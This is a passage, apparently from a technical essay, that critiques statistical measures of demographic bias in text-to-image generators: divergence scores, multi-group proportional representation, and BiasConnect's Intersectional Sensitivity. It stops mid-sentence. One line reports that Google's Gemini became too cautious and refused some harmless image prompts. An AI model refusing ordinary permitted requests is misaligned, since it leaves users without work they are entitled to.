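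The first section's generator produces 400 White women, 100 White men, 100 Black women and 400 Black men. All three measures are 0 for gender alone and for ethnicity alone. For the joint table, compared with 250 in every cell, TVD is 0.30, KL is 0.28 bits and JS is 0.07 bits. KL equals the mutual information here because 250 per cell is also the count expected if gender and ethnicity were independent.

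However, a large joint divergence can occur without any interaction between attributes. Merging cells never increases any of these measures, so the joint value is always at least as large as the value for any one attribute. If a model went from half women to no women and nothing else changed, the joint divergence would rise along with the gender divergence.

Another problem with KL is that, unlike JS and TVD, it is infinite if P has faces in a cell where Q has none. In a set of 1,000 images, the smallest share above zero is 0.001, so KL cannot exceed the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, unless Q has an empty cell. Yet Wei and colleagues report a KL of 15.57 between SANA's faces for "disgusted" and its faces for the plain prompt. A finite value that high requires replacing a zero with a tiny positive number, and the choice of number affects the result. A cell with 10% of the faces in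 P and none in Q adds about 1.2 to KL if the substitute is one in a million, but 2.5 if it is one in a trillion.

The published JS values use natural logarithms for single attributes and base-2 logarithms for joint ones. Proteus drew about 97% men. Compared with an even split, that gives a JS of 0.24 with base 2 and 0.16 with natural logarithms, and the published figure is 0.16. The joint values go up to 0.90, which is possible only with base 2 because the maximum with natural logarithms is 0.69. Dividing the single-attribute values by 0.69 makes the two sets comparable.

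### Why most cells are nearly empty

With the plain prompt, an average of 16.5 of the 24 cells (69%) each held under 1% of a model's faces, with a range from 11 cells for FLUX to 20 for Proteus and SANA. Age alone accounts for a large part of this, though Wei and colleagues present it as evidence of intersectional sparsity.

Only 41 of the 8,000 faces looked 60 or older. Each of the eight models has eight cells for old people, 64 in total, and a cell is nearly empty if it has fewer than ten faces, or 1% of the model's output. Nineteen of the old faces were White men, enough to bring at most one model's cell to ten. No cell had more than seven of the other 22. At least 63 of the 64 cells were therefore nearly empty, almost half of the 132 nearly empty cells in the study. A score for age alone would have shown the same shortage.

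### The world baseline

Wei and colleagues single out young Black women, a category that includes girls. This group made up 1.3% of the faces on average, against a baseline of 5.27%. Earlier audits had found something similar. *A Friendly Face* (2023), which studied three image generators using prompts with trait words such as "poor" and "wealthy," also found very few darker-skinned women.

The 5.27% is the product of three world shares:

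P(young) × P(woman) × P(Black)

The baseline implies that about 17% of the world's population is Black, given that about half of all people are female and a little over 60% are under 40. Wei and colleagues took the age and gender shares from United Nations data. No such data exist for race, so they assigned each country's population to a racial group, counting sub-Saharan African countries as Black. For countries with mixed populations, such as the United States, they used national statistics to divide the population.

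Multiplying the shares assumes that Black people have the same age profile as everyone else, but they are younger on average. The demographic research organization PRB reports in its *Highlights from the 2024 World Population Data Sheet* (2024) that 41% of people in sub-Saharan Africa are under 15, compared with 25% worldwide. The real share of young Black women is therefore probably above 5.27%, and the generators' shortfall somewhat larger than the published ratio of 0.25 suggests.

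The 1.3% is also an average of very different models. Hunyuan, Kolors, Proteus and SANA produced no young Black women at all. The other four averaged 2.65%, and one of them, Wan2.1, exceeded the world baseline:

| Model | Young Black women | Ratio to world baseline | Black faces | Women, all faces | Women among Black faces | Women among other faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 1.9% | 0.36 | 8.8% | 36.0% | 22.7% | 37.3% |
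| SD3 | 0.6% | 0.11 | 13.9% | 17.2% | 4.3% | 19.3% |
| Qwen | 1.7% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 12.7% | 9.5% | 13.5% |
| Wan2.1 | 6.4% | 1.21 | 20.0% | 47.2% | 32.0% | 51.0% |

### The model's own baseline

A model can fall short of the world baseline because it generates few Black faces, few women or few young people, or because women are rarer among its Black faces than among its other faces. Only the last reason is an interaction between gender and ethnicity. An auditor can isolate it by replacing the world shares with the model's own marginal shares, which gives the independence baseline.

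For Wan2.1, the choice of baseline determines whether young Black women appear overrepresented or underrepresented. They made up 6.40% of its output, which is above the world baseline but almost a third below the model's own independence baseline of 9.26%. That baseline is the product of the model's shares of Black faces (20.0%), women (47.2%) and young people (98.1%). Wan2.1 produced the most young Black women of any model but also had the largest difference in conditional shares, with the share of women 19 percentage points lower among Black faces than among other faces.

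Qwen is nearly the opposite case. A fifth of its faces were Black, but it still missed the world baseline by a wide margin, mainly because only 12.7% of all its faces were women. An audit of gender alone would have caught this. The share of women differed by just 4 points between Black and other faces.

FLUX drew about half as many Black faces as the world share implies, and women were rarer among them than among non-Black faces. In SD3's output, Black faces were closer to their world share, but only 6 of the 139 were women. The odds of a face being a woman's were 5.3 times as high among non-Black faces as among Black faces for SD3, compared with 2.2 times for Wan2.1, 2.0 for FLUX and 1.5 for Qwen. SD3 has the strongest association by odds ratio, but Wan2.1 has the strongest by difference in shares.

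None of these gaps would violate subgroup fairness with a tolerance of 0.05. The largest size-weighted deviation is Wan2.1's, at 0.030, and SD3's is 0.018.

### Could the shortfalls be chance?

Wei and colleagues compare the share of young Black women with the world baseline, but they do not test whether it falls below the models' own baselines by more than chance would explain. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, uses their published counts to test this.

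The test keeps the number of women and the number of Black faces fixed and asks how many faces would be both if the model had combined the two at random. With N faces, of which K are Black and a fraction f are women,

expected Black women = K × f

standard deviation = √[K × f × (1 − f) × (N − K)/(N − 1)]

For Wan2.1, the expected number of Black women is 200 × 0.472 = 94.4, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.472 × 0.528 × 800/999) = 6.3. The model produced 64, which is 30.4 fewer than expected, or 4.8 standard deviations.

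| Model | Black women expected | Black women found | Standard deviation | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 31.7 | 20 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| SD3 | 23.9 | 6 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Qwen | 25.5 | 19 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Wan2.1 | 94.4 | 64 | 6.3 | 4.8 |

Chance would produce a gap as large as SD3's or Wan2.1's in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of images. The probability is slightly under 1% for FLUX and about 12% for Qwen, so Qwen's result is compatible with no association.

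These probabilities would be too small if Wei and colleagues had picked the cell because it looked low, but they give historical reasons for their choice, including Crenshaw's analysis of the General Motors case. If they had instead searched all 24 cells in all eight models, a standard correction for 192 tests would require a gap of about 3.7 standard deviations, which SD3 and Wan2.1 would still meet but FLUX would not.

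The table covers Black women of all ages because that comparison needs only two marginal shares. For young Black women, the auditor also needs to know how many faces were young women of any ethnicity. Estimating that number by multiplying the share of young people by the share of women gives shortfalls of roughly 1.5 standard deviations for FLUX, 4.2 for SD3, 1.0 for Qwen and 4.5 for Wan2.1. This estimate assumes that age and gender are unrelated, which is doubtful. If all 360 women in FLUX's set were young, its shortfall would be about 3 standard deviations instead of 1.5. The conclusion for SD3 and Wan2.1 is the same either way.

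The test accounts only for sampling error, not for classifier mistakes. It also has little data for the four models that produced no Black women of any age, because together they generated only 13 Black faces.

### What pooling the models does

Across all eight models, women were 42.5% of the faces but only 17.0% of the Black faces. That 25-point gap overstates the association between gender and ethnicity within individual models. Women were about 95% of SANA's faces and 82% of Hunyuan's, but neither model generated more than a handful of Black faces, so most Black faces came from models with a lower share of women. If gender and ethnicity had been unrelated within each of the four models in the tables, women would still have been only about 28% of their Black faces. More than half of the pooled gap therefore comes from differences between models.

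Averaging also affects the comparison between regions. The largest groups in the Western average were young White men (26.5%) and young White women (26.2%). In the Chinese average they were young Asian women (23.2%) and young White men (22.1%), though most of the Asian women came from Hunyuan, whose faces were about 90% Asian. Wei and colleagues found a joint JS of 0.06 between the two averages, versus a mean of 0.39 between pairs of Western models and 0.37 between pairs of Chinese models. They conclude that a model's region matters much less than the model itself.

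The conclusion may be right, but those figures are not comparable, because averaging several models evens out their extremes. If each region had one model that drew only women and one that drew only men, the two regional averages would be identical (a JS of 0), while the two models within each region would be as different as possible (a JS of 1). It would be fairer to compare the pairs within a region with the 16 pairs of one Western and one Chinese model.

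### Emotion words

Adding an emotion to the prompt changed the demographics of the faces as well as their expressions. The table gives shares pooled over all eight models. The last column shows how much each model's 24-cell table differed from its table for the plain prompt, as an average across models calculated from the published values.

| Prompt | Men | White | Black | Asian | Aged 40 or over | Mean joint JS |
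|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57.6% | 49.0% | 8.0% | 26.3% | 8.1% | |
| Happy | 57.7% | 42.7% | 19.2% | 18.0% | 5.9% | 0.11 |
| Sad | 73.9% | 72.7% | 2.7% | 10.6% | 20.9% | 0.19 |
| Fearful | 73.3% | 81.8% | 3.9% | 5.9% | 23.5% | 0.28 |
| Surprised | 79.5% | 83.9% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0.4% | 0.35 |
| Disgusted | 90.8% | 81.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 43.3% | 0.48 |
| Angry | 95.4% | 63.1% | 13.1% | 2.5% | 59.4% | 0.55 |

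All four negative emotions produced more men, more White faces and more people over 40. Wei and colleagues contrast this with human stereotypes, which link anger and disgust to men but sadness and fear to women. "Surprised" also produced more men, but almost nobody over 40. "Happy" caused the smallest shift in six of the eight models. It left the pooled share of women unchanged, contrary to what the paper's title suggests, but more than doubled the share of Black faces.

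"Angry" was the only negative emotion that raised the share of Black faces. With the plain prompt, the eight models drew 532 Black men and 109 Black women. With "angry," they drew 1,049 Black faces and 366 women across all ethnicities. By the Fréchet bounds, between 0 and 366 of those Black faces were women. At least 683 were therefore men, an increase of at least 28% over the plain prompt.

Which emotion had the larger effect sometimes depends on whether it is measured with KL or JS. For Kolors, KL is 0.92 for "happy" and 0.39 for "sad," while JS is 0.12 and 0.14. An empty cell could explain the reversal. If a cell held no faces for the plain prompt and 3% of the happy ones, and the zero were replaced with one in a trillion, the cell would add about 0.7 to KL but only 0.015 to JS.

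Wei and colleagues write that the joint divergences indicate shifts that no single attribute would reveal. They publish both joint and single-attribute values for only one comparison, and it gives mixed support. In it, they replaced "sad" with "unhappy" and measured the change in each model's output. For FLUX, the joint JS was 0.348, but the JS for age alone was 0.326, so the other attributes and their combinations added little. For Hunyuan, the joint JS was 0.067 and the largest single-attribute JS was 0.015, so changes in how the attributes combine could account for a larger share of the shift.

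For FLUX, Proteus and SANA, replacing "sad" with "unhappy" changed the joint table more than adding "sad" to the plain prompt did, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the emotion and how much from the particular word. Wei and colleagues consider the results robust because both words shifted the faces toward older people, but an audit with one word per emotion cannot separate the emotion's effect from the word's.

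Discarding images may also have distorted the results. The researchers replaced any image in which the software found no face, often because the figure was covering their face with both hands. For "fearful," they discarded 29% of Wan2.1's images and 21% of SD3's. If the models drew women in that pose more often than men, the remaining faces would overstate the share of men.

The language of the prompt can matter even more than the emotion. When Wei and colleagues translated the plain prompt into Chinese for the four Chinese models, the share of women in Kolors's output fell from 46.2% to 0.3%. The other three models showed no comparable drop.

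## Multi-group proportional representation

Wei and colleagues compared 24 cells, most of them nearly empty. Each additional attribute multiplies the number of cells, so an auditor who adds disability or religion soon has more cells than images. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (Oesterling, Verdun and colleagues, 2024) defines a score for image search that lets the auditor choose how much detail to test. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) applies that score to image generators.

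### The largest gap over a family of groups

Multi-group proportional representation (MPR) is

MPR(C, G, R) = max over c in C of |E_G[c(X)] − E_R[c(X)]|

G is the distribution of images that a generator produces for a prompt, R is the reference distribution, and E is an average. Each function c turns an image's labels into a number, such as +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and C is the family of functions the auditor checks. The score is the largest gap between a function's average over G and its average over R, so 0 means that the output matches the reference on every function in C. In practice, the auditor estimates the two averages from k generated images and m reference images.

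Jung and colleagues mostly use decision trees as the family. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an image and returns +1 or −1 at the end of each path. A tree of depth one tests a single attribute. A tree of depth two can test "Woman?" and "Black?", which gives four cells, and it can assign either sign to each cell.

For trees of depth ℓ, the score has a closed form:

MPR = max over I of 2 × TV(G_I, R_I)

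Here I ranges over all sets of ℓ yes-or-no attributes, and TV is the total variation distance between the two joint tables for those attributes. The gap for one tree is the sum of the differences between the tables' cells, each multiplied by the +1 or −1 that the tree assigns to that cell. It is largest when the tree assigns +1 to every overrepresented cell and −1 to every underrepresented one. The gap is then the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance.

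The generator in the first section produced 400 White women, 100 White men, 100 Black women and 400 Black men. If the reference has equal numbers in each of these four groups, both depth-one trees give 0, because half of the generated figures are women and half are Black. At depth two, the best tree returns +1 for White women and Black men and −1 for everyone else. Its average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the generator and 0 for the reference, so MPR is 0.6, twice the distance of 0.30.

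The "group" that produces the 0.6 is White women and Black men combined. A function that singled out Black women would give a gap of only 0.3. The closed form also assumes that a tree splits on the same attributes along every path. A tree that split on ethnicity for women but on age for men could give a higher score.

A tree's depth is measured in yes-or-no questions, and one attribute can take several. Jung and colleagues coded gender as one question, age as another (40 or over) and race as seven. A depth-three tree can therefore combine gender, age and membership in one of the seven racial groups, but it cannot separate all 28 combinations of gender, age and race.

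For "terrorist," Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.48 at depth one, with the question "Middle Eastern?", and 0.79 at depth three, with "Male?" and "Indian?" added. For "thug," Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.81 with "Black?" alone and only 0.84 at depth three. As with Wei and colleagues' joint divergences, a score that rises with depth does not prove an interaction.

### Linear functions leave out the combinations

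Jung and colleagues also suggest linear functions, c(x) = w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, as a cheaper family when there are many attributes. Their formula for this family simplifies to the distance between two average label vectors:

MPR = ‖x̄_G − x̄_R‖

Each entry of an average label vector depends only on the marginal share of one label. Linear MPR with one column per label therefore measures each attribute separately, and it gives the generator above a perfect score of 0. It needs fewer images than deep trees because it doesn't test combinations of attributes.

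In their main retrieval experiments, which used linear functions, Oesterling and colleagues selected 50 face photos for each of ten occupations while keeping MPR low. This balanced gender and ethnicity separately, with the selected photos averaging half men and half women, and 20% each for White, Black, Asian and Indian people. But women were 61% of the White people, 49% of the Black people, 41% of the Indian people and 35% of the Asian people, a gap of 26 percentage points between the highest and lowest shares.

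### Debiasing methods compared

Jung and colleagues used MPR to compare ways of making Stable Diffusion 1.4 more balanced. Entigen adds a sentence about equality to the prompt, FairDiffusion steers the image during generation, and UCE edits the model itself. In this comparison, all three targeted only gender, whereas ITI-GEN targeted gender, age and ethnicity. Jung and colleagues' own method fine-tunes the model with MPR as part of the training objective. The scores are averages over seven occupations, including chef, nurse and taxi driver. The CLIP score measures how well the images match the prompt.

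| Method | MPR, gender | MPR, gender, age and ethnicity | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 1.18 | 1.89 | 0.31 |
| Entigen | 1.05 | 1.61 | 0.30 |
| UCE | 0.80 | 1.56 | 0.31 |
| FairDiffusion | 0.27 | 1.32 | 0.31 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| MPR fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

FairDiffusion cut the gender score by 77% but the combined score by only 30%. A developer who looked only at gender would think the problem was mostly solved. In a separate test with the prompt "CEO," UCE did worse than the unmodified model when the family of functions included race.

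The table does not show whether FairDiffusion left gender imbalanced within ethnic groups. FairDiffusion did not target age or ethnicity, and skews in those two attributes alone could explain a high combined score. The fine-tuned model's first place is also less surprising because it was trained to minimize the same metric.

The scale of the scores is also unclear. With two categories and an even reference, the total variation distance cannot exceed 0.5, so the closed form cannot exceed 1, yet the unmodified model's gender score is 1.18. The table must therefore use another family of functions or another coding of the labels, and Jung and colleagues do not specify which. Linear functions would allow scores up to 1.41 if "man" and "woman" each had a column coded −1 or +1, but then even the table's combined column would reflect only marginal shares. Methods can be compared within a column of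 the table, but the values should not be compared with the scores for "thug" or "terrorist."

### How many attributes an audit can handle

A richer family can detect more patterns, but it also fits more noise. Jung and colleagues give a bound on the estimation error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

|estimated MPR − true MPR| ≤ 2𝓡_G(C) + 2𝓡_R(C) + B × √[ln(2/δ) / (2(k + m))]

B is the range of the functions, which is 2 if they return −1 or +1. The two 𝓡 terms are Rademacher complexities, one for the generated images and one for the reference images. Each measures how well the best-matching function in C fits labels of +1 or −1 assigned to the images by coin toss. If functions in C can fit random labels well, they can also show gaps between the generated and reference images that are due only to chance.

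The last term is too small as published. It divides by the total number of images, so a large enough reference set would bring it close to zero even if the auditor had generated only one image. The standard derivation has 1/k + 1/m in place of 1/(k + m). With 1,000 generated images, 1,000 reference images and δ = 0.05, this raises the term from 0.06 to 0.12. For 24 equally filled cells, the complexity terms add about 0.49, so the bound allows an error of roughly 0.6.

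Actual errors are usually much smaller, but they follow the same pattern. Jung and colleagues estimated the score for "CEO" repeatedly and compared each result with the score from 5,000 images. The largest error fell as the number of images grew and was larger for deeper trees.

No one can audit every cell when there are many attributes. Twenty-seven yes-or-no attributes produce 2²⁷ cells, or about 134 million. An average of ten images per cell would require 1.3 billion images, and a set of 1,000 images would leave at least 99.999% of the cells empty. Jung and colleagues make the same argument, but they write that 27 attributes produce over 7 billion groups. That is wrong for yes-or-no attributes, since it would take 33 of them to pass 7 billion.

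The source they cite, *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, 2022), studies the related question of whether a classifier is more accurate for every group when it uses personal attributes. With 19 yes-or-no attributes, no test could reliably verify this, even with data on 8 billion people (about 15,000 per group).

Shallow trees avoid most of this problem. With 27 attributes and depth three, there are 2,925 sets of three attributes with eight cells each, and 1,000 images would put an average of 125 in each cell. However, trees of this depth miss any pattern that is visible only when four attributes are combined.

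### A perfectly even generator scores above zero

Suppose a generator gives all K cells exactly the same probability. In a finite sample, some cells will still come out slightly too full and others too empty. Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences, so these chance errors accumulate instead of canceling. For n images, the expected distance from equal cells is about

E[TV] ≈ √[(K − 1) / (2πn)]

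This is half of an approximation in *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016), which credits it to *On Learning Distributions from their Samples* (Kamath, Orlitsky and colleagues, 2015). It follows from the normal approximation, under which the observed share of a cell with probability p differs from p by an average of √[2p(1 − p)/(πn)]. With p = 1/K, summing this over K cells and halving the total gives the formula. When there are many cells, K − 1 is close to K.

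| Cells | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.011 |
| 24 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.019 |

With 24 cells and 1,000 images, the closed form doubles the score from 0.06 to 0.12, so an auditor who set a tolerance of 0.1 would usually fail a flawless generator. Sampling the reference as well raises the score further, as does taking the largest value over many sets of attributes.

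The bias in the score is greatest for generators close to the reference. If a cell is far above its target, chance errors in either direction roughly cancel on average. A strongly skewed model therefore gets about the right score, while a successfully debiased one looks worse than it is. Two debiased models can also get different scores only because one audit generated more images.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that many summaries of group differences have this upward bias, including the largest deviation from the average and the mean absolute deviation. For the variance between groups, the bias has an exact form:

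expected variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups

An auditor can estimate the last term and subtract it. On one real dataset, uncorrected measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

Bootstrapping makes the bias worse because it repeatedly resamples the generated images with replacement, and each draw adds a second layer of sampling error. Jung and colleagues report averages over 100 such samples. For an even generator with 24 cells and 1,000 images, this would raise the expected distance from 0.06 to about 0.09, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, which is small enough to make the departure from zero look real.

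A simple check is to draw 1,000 labels at random from the reference distribution, compute the score, and repeat this many times. The results show what a perfect generator would score with that sample size.

### Which reference?

MPR works with any reference distribution, and the choice of distribution can reverse the conclusion. Jung and colleagues demonstrate this with the prompt "A photo of a computer programmer for the ENIAC," an early electronic computer programmed by six women. They compared the gender balance of the generated programmers with an equal split and with the top 100 Google Images results for the same prompt.

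| Method | Equal shares | Google Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| UCE | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Entigen | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| FairDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.33 | 0.83 |

FairDiffusion is almost perfect by one standard and far off by the other, with the same near-even split of men and women.

These scores seem to be plain total variation distances, without the factor of two, because Jung and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.01 for the unmodified model's score of 0.40. That fits a plain distance, for which 0.40 means 90% men and the standard deviation between samples of 1,000 images is about 0.01. If the score included the factor of two, 0.40 would mean 70% men and the standard deviation would be about 0.03.

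The reference on that scale was not the historical record. The first four methods all score exactly 0.29 higher against Google Images, which implies that women make up about 79% of the search results. Jung and colleagues call this reference "women-only," but an evenly split generator would score 0.5 against a set of only women. ITI-GEN's two scores differ by 0.50, which is impossible for a single set of images, so the two tests may have used different ITI-GEN images.

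Search results are also a risky reference because they can be biased. Oesterling and colleagues cite a finding that women were 10% of the top 100 Google Images results for "CEO" in 2015, although 28% of US chief executives were women. Measured against those results, a generator would have scored best if 10% of the CEOs it drew were women. They warn that MPR passes on any bias in the reference, and recommend that auditors build reference sets with the people affected.

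Equal shares can also be the wrong target. In February 2024, three weeks after its Gemini app began generating images of people, Google paused the feature following complaints about historically inaccurate images, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. The images included racially diverse German soldiers from 1943.

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range is clearly wrong. A request for football players may call for people of several ethnicities, while "a white veterinarian with a dog" does not. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

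The diverse soldiers would have improved Gemini's MPR if the reference were equal shares, but worsened it if the reference were historical. Jung and colleagues therefore propose a separate reference for each prompt, so that a generator asked for a player at the men's 2022 World Cup is not penalized for drawing only men. But someone still has to decide which prompts should use historical data, which current statistics and which equal shares. A developer who makes that decision alone can choose the reference that gives the best score. Even with the right reference, MPR would not have detected Gemini's refusals, because it uses only the images that a model produces.

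### Gender within each ethnicity

Unlike subgroup fairness, MPR penalizes a generator for leaving out an ethnic group. A set of 500 White women and 500 White men scores 1.0 against equal cells. But MPR mixes the frequency of each ethnicity with the gender split inside it, as the distance from equal cells does. The first section's set of 450 White women, 450 White men, 50 Black women and 50 Black men therefore scores 0.8, worse than the 0.6 in the worked example, even though each ethnicity is split evenly by gender.

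As with subgroup fairness, small groups have little influence on the result. If the reference is 2% Black and evenly split by gender, the earlier set of 490 White women, 490 White men and 20 Black men has a total variation distance of 0.01. With 1,000 images, a generator that matched the reference perfectly would have a distance of about 0.015 from chance alone, so the distance would not reveal the absence of Black women.

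*HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also does not measure gender bias within ethnic groups, although it includes a "conditional" score. It uses a separate entropy score for each of gender, age and race to calculate how evenly a model's figures are spread over the categories. It combines the three scores with a geometric mean, so a generator that draws only men gets about 0.01 out of 1 even if its ages and ethnicities are perfectly balanced. The conditional score repeats this calculation for prompts with words such as "aggressive" or "poor", so it is conditional on the wording of the prompt, not the ethnicity of the figure. The generator in the worked example would get a perfect score for gender and ethnicity.

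To measure gender within ethnicity, an auditor can restrict both the generated images and the reference to one ethnicity label e and apply the depth-one gender test to what remains:

gap(e) = 2 × |P_G(woman | e) − P_R(woman | e)|

In the worked example, the gap is 0.6 for both White and Black figures. In the set with 450 White women, it is 0 for both. No fixed function c in the original definition can produce this gap for every generator, because a conditional share is a ratio of two averages and each c gives only one average. Restricting the measure to one ethnic group also shrinks the sample. If only 20 of 1,000 figures are Black and the generator draws Black women and men equally often, the gap among them will still average about 0.18 by chance, compared with 0.025 for gender in the full set.

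## BiasConnect: changing the ethnicity in the prompt and measuring gender

Identity prompts can also help predict the side effects of debiasing. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) use them to estimate whether balancing a generator's output by ethnicity would improve or worsen its gender balance. They call their method BiasConnect and its score Intersectional Sensitivity.

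The method works for any pair of attributes. Shukla and colleagues applied it to 26 occupations and eight attributes, including gender, ethnicity, age, clothing and emotion. They used five openly available image models, among them Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.

### From prompts to a score

To measure how ethnicity affects gender among athletes, for example, the auditor takes five steps:

1. Write a neutral prompt, "a photo of an athlete," and six versions that each add an ethnicity: White, African American, Asian, South Asian, Middle Eastern or Hispanic.
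2. Generate 48 images for each prompt.
3. Use MiniGPT-v2, a model that answers questions about images, to check that each image shows a person and to label that person male or female.
4. Add up the labels from the six ethnicity prompts. This pooled set simulates a generator that draws all six groups equally often.
5. Compare the gender split in the neutral set and in the pooled set with a reference distribution, here half women and half men.

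The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into another. Moving part of a distribution costs the size of that part times the distance it moves. If "woman" and "man" are one unit apart and women's share is p, the distance from an even split is |p − ½|, which cannot exceed ½. Shukla and colleagues rescale the distance to run from 0 to 1, so for gender it is

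w = 2 × |p − ½|

Intersectional Sensitivity (IS) is the distance before the intervention minus the distance after it:

IS = w(neutral) − w(pooled)

A positive score means that balancing ethnicity brings gender closer to the target, and a negative score means that it moves gender further away.

The gender balance for the neutral prompt limits the possible values of IS. If a generator draws only men for that prompt, IS cannot be below 0, because the balance cannot get any worse, and if it starts with an even split, IS cannot be above 0. IS also does not depend on which gender is in the majority. If women's share fell from 70% to 30%, IS would be 0, because both shares are 20 points from an even split.

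### What pooling hides

Suppose three generators each draw women in 18 of 48 images for the neutral prompt, a share of 37.5%, so w(neutral) is 0.25. The auditor then names three ethnicities and generates 48 images for each.

| Generator | White women | Black women | South Asian women | Pooled share of women | w(pooled) | IS | Average of the three separate distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
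| A | 18 | 15 | 3 | 25% | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 42 | 24 | 6 | 50% | 0 | +0.25 | 0.50 |
| C | 24 | 24 | 24 | 50% | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |

For generator A, the pooled set has 36 women in 144 images, or 25%. The distance from an even split rises from 0.25 to 0.50, so IS is −0.25. Most of the change comes from the South Asian figures. Without them, women's share would be 34.4% and IS would be −0.06.

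Generators B and C both score +0.25, the best possible from this starting point. But women are 87.5% of B's White figures and 12.5% of its South Asian figures, while C splits every group evenly. B's opposite skews cancel in the pooled set, as they did in the overall gender share in the first section. They don't cancel in the last column, which is the average of distances calculated separately for each ethnicity. The separate shares are even more informative, and an auditor who has computed IS already has them.

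Opposite shifts also occur in practice. In a doctoral thesis that includes this work, *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, Shukla (2025) found that the ratio of men to women in images was higher for "pharmacist in Asia" and "pharmacist in Africa" than for the neutral prompt, but lower for "pharmacist in Europe."

Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Connect*, an earlier version of the paper, also ran a chi-square test on the table of ethnicity by gender. Unlike IS, this test compares ethnic groups with each other, so it would easily detect B's skews (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹²). However, they kept only pairs of attributes with p-values of at most 0.0001. Generator A, with p ≈ 0.0009, would miss that cutoff even though it drew only three South Asian women in 48 images. The test also leaves out the neutral prompt. If naming an ethnicity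 cut women's share to 25% for every group, the test would find nothing, while IS would be −0.25.

### The athlete example

Shukla and colleagues report a score of −0.40 for the effect of ethnicity on gender among athletes. In the earlier version, they did not rescale the distance and reported the same result as −0.198. Naming the six ethnicities thus moved the gender split about 20 percentage points further from even, for example from 40% women to 20%.

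BiasConnect attributes this to the South Asian athletes, whom the model drew mostly as men. That can only be part of the explanation, because South Asian figures make up just a sixth of the pooled set. If women were 50% of the athletes for the neutral prompt and for the other five ethnicities, and none of the South Asian athletes were women, the pooled share of women would be 41.7% and the score −0.17. No other starting share would let this group alone lower the score by more. For the score to reach −0.40, women must also have been rarer in some of the other groups than in the neutral set.

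The result is also imprecise. If women's share fell from 40% to 20%, the 95% margin of error with only 48 neutral images would be about 0.3 either way. Shukla and colleagues chose this example from thousands of possible combinations of occupation, model and attributes, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

### Do the scores predict what debiasing does?

To test the predictions, Shukla and colleagues debiased Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ITI-GEN, one attribute at a time, and recalculated the scores from the new images. The predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.65 across the 26 occupations, reaching 0.91 for musicians. In the earlier version, which included only pairs that passed the chi-square test, the correlation was 0.997 for nurses but 0.399 for pharmacists. When they debiased Stable Diffusion 3.5 by rewriting the prompts instead, the average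 correlation was 0.95. They call this unsurprising because the rewritten prompts resemble those used for the predictions.

Part of the correlation comes from how the scores are calculated. The predicted and actual scores subtract the predicted and actual final distances, respectively, from the same starting distance. If the starting, predicted and actual distances were unrelated but varied equally, the two scores would still have a correlation of 0.5. A stricter test would compare predictions for one affected attribute at a time, such as the effects of age, ethnicity and clothing on gender among nurses. The starting distance would then be the same for every comparison and could not contribute to the correlation.

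In the same experiment, debiasing one attribute moved another further from its target in 29.4% of cases across all pairs of attributes and all 26 occupations. This count includes every score below zero, however small, and Shukla and colleagues did not test whether the changes exceeded sampling error. Chance alone would make some scores negative even if debiasing had no side effects, so the 29.4% does not measure how often debiasing causes meaningful harm. It also covers all eight attributes, so the rate for ethnicity and gender alone could be quite different.

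Other studies support the broader finding of side effects. Luo and colleagues tested three debiasing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that changing one demographic attribute often affected others. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* that earlier methods could also change the background. When these methods changed the man's race in images of "a successful man with his house," they altered the house too.

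The same prompt change can raise women's share of the images in one model and lower it in another. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) added a request for diversity to prompts for athletes. Women's share rose from 0% to 100% in Stable Diffusion XL Turbo but fell from 40% to 22% in FLUX.1-dev. With only ten images per prompt, the fall in FLUX.1-dev could easily be chance, unlike the rise in Stable Diffusion XL Turbo.

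Shukla and colleagues also built InterMit, an algorithm that uses Intersectional Sensitivity and the user's priorities to choose which attribute to debias next. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, InterMit reduced the average remaining bias to 0.33 in 2.38 steps, compared with 0.52 in 3.15 steps for ITI-GEN, although the two methods also changed the images in different ways.

### Sample size

To justify using 48 images, Shukla and colleagues recalculated their scores with fewer. The scores changed by 10.5% when they removed 8 images and by 31.3% when they removed 32. They argue that a model tends to repeat the same demographic pattern, such as drawing every nurse as a woman, so a moderately smaller sample gives similar results.

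But the remaining 40 images are also part of the original 48, so the two sets are bound to look alike. An auditor would want to know how much the score would change with 48 new images. For a share with variance σ² per image, the variance of the difference between two independent sets of 48 is

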